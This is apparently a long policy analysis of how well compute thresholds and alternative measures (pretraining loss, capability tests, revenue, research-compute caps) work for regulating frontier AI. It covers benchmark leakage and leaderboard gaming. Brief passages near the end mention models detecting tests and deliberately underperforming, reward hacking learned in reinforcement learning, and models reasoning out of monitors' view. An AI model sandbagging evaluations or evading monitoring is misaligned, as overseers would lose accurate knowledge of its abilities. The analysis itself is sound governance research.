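The most useful comparison for now may be with work that no threshold covers. In image recognition, the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 system fell 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year, according to research that Gundlach and Fogelson's paper cites. The small models in the training contest are far below any legal threshold, and they improve about as fast. Inference is unregulated at any scale, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make it about three times more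 efficient each year. That matches the historical rate for training, although the two rates are not independent, since a better-trained small model also takes less compute to run.

President Biden's order also created a possible natural experiment. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A researcher could take the 15 months the order was in force and compare biological models near that threshold with image or speech models trained with similar compute, which the order didn't cover. Few developers train biological models that large, so the result would probably be inconclusive.

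These efficiency studies were designed to measure progress, and none of them compares developers who face a threshold with developers who don't. Their estimates also differ by much more than any likely effect of the law. Over two years, the lowest and highest rates in the table imply gains that differ by a factor of more than 150, while the developer in the toy model needed a factor of 2.1.

### Does cost explain the shift?

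Cost savings explain most of the decoupling. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new methods save $180 million on one model. The legal duty in the toy model costs $5 million, less than 3% of that, so a developer would have adopted reasoning techniques with or without a threshold. The efficiency gains before 2023 cannot be a response to the laws either, because the laws did not exist yet.

But developers have not been economising overall. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its main model took less compute to train. The company was spending its money where it would gain the most capability soonest, and competition and deadlines probably mattered as much as the price of chips. A compute threshold adds little to an incentive that strong, except when a developer is choosing between two training plans that cost about the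 same and fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

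## What has commercial competition done to reported compute and scores?

Researchers who study how capability depends on compute rely largely on numbers from developers, who publish them partly to win customers and investors. A developer can gain by appearing to have used very little compute, or a great deal, and it nearly always gains from a high test score. If developers slant the numbers, the link between compute and capability can seem to weaken when only the reporting has changed.

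### The $5.6 million model

In its report on V3, DeepSeek (2024) put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million, which is the product of two numbers:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5.576 million

A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and all later training took 5,000. The $2 is an assumed price for renting an H800 for an hour. Buying the 2,048 chips would have cost far more, about $61 million if each cost, say, $30,000.

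DeepSeek wrote that the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute spending at three other developers. If DeepSeek's share was similar, compute for the whole project cost about $25 million to $58 million, before salaries. V3 also learned to reason partly from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the published costs don't list that model's training.

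The number of hours is believable. To perform V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, the chips must have averaged about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is normal. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours from scaling formulas, roughly 10% below DeepSeek's figure.

But many people took $5.6 million for the full cost of developing a leading model. *LLMs4All* (2025), an academic review, compares the figure with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 without mentioning the costs DeepSeek left out. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company, as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. The cost figure had already been public for a month, so the release of R1 and the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app probably mattered at least as much.

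GPT-4 cost 9 to 18 times as much as V3 by those estimates, but Epoch AI's figure for its training compute is only about six times V3's. The two models came out 21 months apart, so training compute fell by a factor of a little under three per year, close to the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so the real efficiency gain was larger, but the comparison gives little sign of a sudden break from the earlier trend.

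Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. DeepSeek's count was roughly the right one for his purpose, because it left out exploratory research, as the EU's own rules for counting compute do.

Other developers have published narrower figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a cost of $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model. This covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. MiniMax had first further pretrained an earlier model on 7.5 trillion tokens, which by 6ND took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Even running at peak 16-bit speed for the full three weeks, the 512 chips would have performed less than half that many operations.

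### Large clusters and missing totals

American developers more often advertise large amounts of compute, as xAI did with Grok 3. Anthropic has announced a partnership for "multiple gigawatts" of computing capacity, but it is hard to infer much about any particular model from such announcements. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, a million H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days, yet McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. These figures are compatible because the company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

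Training compute totals for individual models have become harder to find. OpenAI published the total for GPT-3 in 2020, about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. In March 2023 it withheld the figure for GPT-4, along with the model's size and hardware, citing competition and safety. President Biden's order came seven months later, so a compute threshold can't explain that decision.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores leading developers on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which had new questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

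Developers that release model weights usually disclose more, but in different units. The table uses figures from *Buy versus Build an LLM* and assumes 20% to 60% utilisation where the token count is missing.

| Model | Figures disclosed | Training compute an outsider can infer (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion parameters, about 15 trillion tokens, about 6 million H200-hours | 6.3 × 10^24 |
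| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens, 2.788 million H800-hours | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 billion active parameters, 2.1 million H100-hours | 1.5 to 4.5 × 10^24 |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | 47 billion active parameters, 2,016 H800 chips | No useful estimate |

### How scores rise without ability

Developers have an even simpler interest in benchmark scores, since higher is always better. One problem is leakage, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways this can happen. A developer may collect the benchmark's files from the web, collect blog posts that explain the answers, fine-tune a model on datasets that contain similar questions, or deliberately include test questions to climb a leaderboard.

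Researchers can measure leakage by testing models on new questions of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues, cited in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions. In another study, reordering the answer options cut scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by up to 13%.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that leaked questions make models look more capable than they are and distort the apparent speed of progress. Once a question has leaked, it is less useful for telling strong models from weak ones. Most of the useful information in an old benchmark therefore comes from the few questions that are still hard and haven't leaked.

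Some developers check for leakage, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) devotes a section to it. According to *Section 6*, which summarises the card's capability results, the model still showed gains on a programming benchmark after Anthropic removed problems the model might have memorised. Anthropic left out another benchmark because it could not rule out leakage.

A developer can also submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings:

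P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. If model A leads by 100 points, it should win about 64% of the time.

Singh and Nan's team found that the Arena let a few companies test models privately and withhold the scores. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 private versions on the main leaderboard and Meta tested 27, shortly before it released Llama 4. The team found no private tests by academic groups.

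To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, the difference was luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies with that margin, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, except that the developer selects for noise on purpose. The excess would shrink as the published version collected more votes.

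Choosing among versions that really differ has a more lasting effect. Two versions of another model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Meta went further with Llama 4 by advertising a score of 1,417 for an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released ranked far lower.

Training on Arena data also raises scores. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a fixed fine-tuning budget from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks improved little. An analyst who measured capability by ArenaHard would see a large efficiency gain with no change in compute. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

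Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and the Arena's organisers disputed some of their findings. Some of the gain from Arena data may also be real, because a model that learns what users like is more useful to them, but the test with identical copies is harder to dispute.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Companies' own safety rules can create similar incentives. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) had to run new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run, and every three months regardless. It planned to track effective compute using measures such as loss on test data.

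Because effective compute includes gains in efficiency, the middle developer in the toy model could not have avoided Anthropic's trigger by raising A.

Anthropic also wanted a safety margin, so it aimed to design tests that would give a warning when a model's effective compute was still only one-sixth of the dangerous level. If a model showed no warning signs in one round of tests, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next round and still be below that level.

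This proved hard to do. In a review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. In October 2024 it dropped the margin and extended the testing interval from three months to six. It said frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve the tests. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called the new rule weaker because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due.

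Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but called how to measure effective compute an open research question. Anthropic had no good measure of gains from fine-tuning and similar methods, so it required new tests once six months' worth of that work had accumulated. The lack of a measure mattered more as developers came to rely on reinforcement learning.

According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy required no new tests. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, which a company exploiting its own rule would be unlikely to do. Releasing many small upgrades would not have evaded the rule either, because Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had a full assessment.

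In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Under the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. No fixed increase in compute triggers either document.

The reasons Anthropic (2026) gave mostly concern the old policy's capability thresholds. Models had approached the thresholds, but tests could not settle whether they had crossed them, and one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report a further reason, which is close to Goodhart's law. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt expensive safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. There is no public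 evidence that Anthropic acted on this incentive.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic now tracks overall capability with its own version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Such an index would be hard to inflate by tuning a model to one test. But outsiders cannot check the internal results, and Mythos Preview's score is less certain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

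### False figures and flattering ones

Most of the documented cases involve true figures chosen to impress. DeepSeek's reported training hours are consistent with its model's size and training data, and real people cast the Arena votes. No leading developer is publicly known to have invented a compute total. Deliberately training on test questions would come close to faking a score, but a lower score on new questions doesn't show whether test questions were included in training on purpose. Meta's Llama 4 score is more borderline, because it was accurate for a model that the public could not download.

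False and flattering figures distort a fitted trend in different ways. In Ho and Denain's formula, K = m · ln(C) + b, the slope m is 0.168 and b measures the quality of the method. If a developer reported half its true compute, the estimate of its b would be about 0.12 too high. If every developer had always done this, estimates of yearly progress would still be right. If developers started doing it when a law took effect, the data would show a sudden jump in efficiency that never happened.

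Inflated scores distort the estimated efficiency gain more if the inflation grows. If leakage and tuning added another 0.05 to leading models' measured capability each year, only 0.247 of the yearly 0.297 rise in b would be real, and the efficiency gain would be about 4.4-fold a year instead of sixfold.

Selective disclosure changes which models are in the sample. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to be documented or to count as notable. The small models in the sample are therefore likely to be unusually good, which makes extra compute look less valuable than it is. If an analyst estimated m at 0.14 from such a sample, the same yearly rise in b would imply an eightfold gain.

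When developers disclose nothing and analysts infer compute from performance, the estimates can hide both bunching and decoupling. For image and video models, which have no standard benchmarks, Epoch AI used evidence such as user preference tests to estimate compute. Tuning a model to the tests also raises outsiders' estimates of its compute. By Ho and Denain's formula, a gain of 0.1 in measured capability would multiply the estimate by about 1.8.

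*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) avoids this problem by using only models with known compute. It estimates the best score achievable with a given amount of compute on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. A simple S-shaped curve fitted these models about as well as a more flexible one. The paper also checks for scores that rise suspiciously after a benchmark's release. But as fewer developers disclose their compute, this method has fewer models to use, and a growing share of them come from developers that want to publish their figures.

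## Would another measure or a moving threshold hold up better?

Developers have a reason to change their results on any measure that triggers legal duties. To get under a compute threshold, the middle developer in the toy model had to find a training method about twice as efficient. Another measure would hold up better if it were harder to avoid, or if developers could avoid it only by making their models less dangerous.

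### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an alternative in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness the result. He therefore proposes that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

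OpenAI also published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732 in November, and at the recent pace OpenAI would reach that level two and a half to four months from then. The sample is small, however, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

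Loss has a clear advantage over compute because a better pretraining method lowers the loss. The middle developer in the toy model could not use such a method to escape a loss limit, and ordinary progress in pretraining would not erode the limit. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes called loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses too. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. An internal model from November 2026 reached 0.225. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the two companies' figures are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

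Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he would keep it as an early warning. Pachocki argues, in 机器之心's summary, that this one number covers a broad range of abilities and doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmark scores do. It may also signal abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

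One is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
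| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A compute threshold handles this case better because both the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

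The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo had raised a similar concern about existing laws in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). He warned that these laws were largely based on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, at a time when companies were turning to other methods. A limit on loss would rely on that assumption even more heavily.

Kaplan's next objection is Goodhart's law. A developer could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the finished model. For example, it could change the usual schedule of making smaller and smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. It could also train the model partly on a different objective, or use training data that differs in format from the test data. The developer would lose little revenue by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining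 loss. But to lower its score on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

Forum users disagreed about how serious this problem is. In a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that a developer could surely raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. An outside evaluator with access to the model might catch some of this sabotage by training the model a little further on ordinary text. If the loss dropped suddenly, the developer had probably left pretraining unfinished.

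Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one model's developer splits the file into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 1.2. If the other's splits it into 400, the loss per token is 0.75, and that model appears much closer to a limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.3 for both models. OpenAI employees said that such adjustments would be easy, but that they were not yet making a specific proposal.

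Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on loss could make AI less safe. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would train smaller models and add much more reinforcement learning, perhaps even moving some ordinary text prediction into that stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. A badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways, and more reinforcement learning amplifies the effect.

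Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four Claude models from the same generation, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at detecting tests, so it may have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

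However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. If he is right about reinforcement learning, a limit on loss would push developers towards a more dangerous method, and so fail in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong sense.

### Lowering the line to 10^25

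A simpler change would be to keep compute as the measure and lower the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic published two policy frameworks, one of which asked for government power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Since then it has also called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, 机器之心 reports. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, used the same figure.

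David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

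Four days later, Anthropic undercut that figure by disclosing that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of Sacks's figure. Some newer models may have reached 10^27, but if Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is right, they used only about seven times the proposed threshold.

Sacks has a better case on small companies. At the toy model's invented price, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million, which a start-up could raise. Epoch AI's 2025 list had 33 models above 10^25 and only two with estimates above 10^26. A revenue test would address most of his objection by exempting small developers from the expensive duties. Any developer that sells a model above 10^25 FLOP in Europe already has duties there.

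Safety advocates attacked the leaked bill for the opposite reason. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that it was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise it.

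California took up the lower threshold on 7 December. Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would revise SB 53 to cover models above 10^25 FLOP, strengthen enforcement and place independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The evaluators could matter as much as the new threshold. If they can see how developers plan their training runs, they may notice when a developer cuts one short to stay under the threshold.

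Getting under the lower threshold would be much harder at first. To train its model with 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, the middle developer would need a method about 21 times as efficient as the reference method, compared with 2.1 times for the current threshold. But if efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, it would rise that much through ordinary progress in about 20 months.

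Lowering the threshold tenfold once would not make up for the progress since President Biden's order. Between October 2023 and December 2026, yearly gains of 2.8 to 6 times would compound to a factor of roughly 25 to 260. But a threshold low enough to offset all of that would cover many ordinary models. Legislators have to decide whether to regulate every model above a fixed level of capability, in which case the threshold should fall as methods improve, or only the leading models, in which case it may need to rise as developers use more compute.

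### Tests of capability

Regulators could avoid such adjustments by basing duties on a model's capability. The duties would apply to any model that scored above a set level, however it was trained, so a developer could escape them only by lowering the score.

Lowering a model's score on a broad index to stay under a threshold would mean giving up a lot of performance. Anthropic's November internal model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, so bringing it down to Fable 5.2's score would take away more than the 4.7 points that separated Fable 5.1 from Fable 5. Developers also normally tune their models to score well on benchmarks, and wanting to impress customers would give them a reason not to lower their scores to avoid the law.

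Customers care much less about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A developer could lower its model's score on a test of that ability at little commercial cost by removing the relevant training data, which would be a good outcome if the model lost the ability. But it could also lower the score while the ability remained, by training the model to refuse such questions, testing it with weak settings, or skipping the techniques that bring out its full ability.

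Tests also come late, and they are becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, so a model might do badly on purpose even if its developer wanted an honest result.

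### Tests of the developer

A law could also apply to companies instead of models. California already limits its heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, though the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others leaves open which companies to cover.

Revenue is expensive to reduce, and no company would turn away $100 million in sales to avoid a safety framework that costs $5 million. Splitting the company would not help in California either, because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue. The main weakness of a revenue threshold is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the most capable model and still be below the limit. Because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can also be exempt for many months.

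A threshold based on research spending would cover such a laboratory, and it would count the exploratory work that compute thresholds leave out. If the middle developer spent $100 million looking for a more efficient method, that money would count towards the spending limit, whereas under a compute threshold it would help the developer stay below the limit.

Developers would respond by relabelling their spending. An engineer who speeds up a chatbot may also be making the next training run cheaper, and a company could call that work "product maintenance". Zhao Chen and colleagues found the reverse in a 2021 study of China, where firms labelled other expenses as research to qualify for a tax cut. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of the research spending that firms reported. To check such claims, auditors would have to understand the work.

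### Caps on research compute

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, would restrict AI research directly. It would cap the share of compute a developer can use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and require developers to wait before using a new model for AI research. It could also limit how fast capabilities advance, and the government would adjust the limits over time, according to Mowshowitz.

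Stein-Perlman argues that developers keep discovering better methods under any limit on finished models, so capability can jump as soon as someone lifts or ignores the limit. A cap on research compute should slow those discoveries because they depend on that compute.

But a developer can lower research's share of its compute without doing less research. Suppose the cap is 30% and a developer uses 50 of its 100 units of compute for research. It could comply by moving 20 units from research to customers, or by keeping all 50 research units and adding 67 units for customers, since 50 is about 30% of 167. If customers pay enough for the extra compute, the second option costs the developer nothing. A share cap would therefore restrain a company with a large, growing business less than a laboratory with few customers.

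It would also depend on what counts as research. An AI agent that improves training code uses the same chips as one that builds a customer's website, so inspectors would need records of individual tasks. The delay on new models has a similar weakness, because a developer could call a new model a small update to an old one. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon was uneasy about fractional caps but supported other parts of the bill.

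### Combining measures

Kaplan proposes tracking loss, a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept, would check the figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that developers wait some days before using new frontier models for AI research.

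How well a combination holds up depends on how the law joins its parts. Suppose avoiding one measure costs c₁ and avoiding another costs c₂:

Duties apply if a developer exceeds both limits: cost of avoidance = min(c₁, c₂)

Duties apply if it exceeds either limit: cost of avoidance ≈ c₁ + c₂

In the toy model, suppose the middle developer can stay under the compute threshold by spending $107 million on better methods, which saves it $105 million on compute, for a net cost of $2 million. Staying under a revenue limit would cost it $50 million in lost profit. If duties that cost $5 million apply only to developers over both limits, as with the heavier duties in SB 53, it can escape them for $2 million. If exceeding either limit triggers the duties, escaping them costs $52 million, so the developer complies. But this second rule also covers more small companies and harmless models.

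Adding a loss limit to a compute threshold in this way would do little to stop deliberate avoidance, because developers can easily make the loss look worse. But it would cover models that had dropped below the compute threshold through ordinary progress in pretraining, as long as their developers weren't trying to hide anything. That would still be somewhat useful, since most of the decoupling so far seems to come from ordinary progress.

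### A threshold that moves by rule

Legislators could write the adjustment into the law, for example by dividing the threshold by six every year. If methods also improved sixfold a year, a model just below the threshold would always have the same capability. The middle developer could still avoid the duties, but it would have to stay about 2.1 times as efficient as the rest of the field. Under a fixed threshold, it would only have to wait until everyone's methods had improved that much.

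Lucas's argument applies to the rule for changing a threshold as much as to the threshold itself. If developers know the threshold will fall in January, and the law exempts existing models, some will hurry to finish training in December. British banks did something similar when they built up deposits ahead of the corset.

Calculating the threshold from what developers report, for instance as a tenth of the previous year's largest training run, would be worse. Each leading developer would know that a larger run would raise the threshold for everyone, including itself, and a smaller one would lower it. Economists call a related problem in planned economies the ratchet effect. Factory managers held back output because planners used this year's results to set next year's target. A rule based on the calendar, or on efficiency gains in small models that no law covers, would be harder for one developer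 to influence. But it could be badly wrong, since estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 1.6-fold to 20-fold. If the threshold fell sixfold a year while methods improved only 2.8-fold, it would be about ten times too low after three years.

California's legislators decide whether to change the threshold, with yearly advice from a state department. Developers can't calculate the next threshold in advance, but they can lobby over it and will usually have months of warning.

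### Designating models below the line

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can act faster by designating individual models below 10^25 FLOP. It can consider evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

This power gives developers less reason to stop just below the threshold. In the toy model, a developer that avoids the duties saves their $5 million cost. If it expects an 80% chance of designation anyway, its expected saving is only $1 million. The law would then change its decision only if better methods cost between $105 million and $106 million, instead of between $105 million and $110 million. To lower the chance of designation, the developer would have to make the model less capable or less widely used, or persuade the Commission that it was.

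The power's usefulness depends on what the Commission knows. Officials have to notice the model, gather evidence and be ready to defend the decision in court, and by then the model may have been on sale for months. It helps that they can ask for documents on models below the threshold. Discretion also makes the law less predictable for the small companies Sacks worries about, because a company that carefully stayed below the threshold could still face the full set of duties.

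SB 53 gives California no equivalent power, so a frontier Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP is exempt there unless AB 1 or a similar bill passes. In Europe the same model is over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would need its power of designation only for models at or below that threshold.
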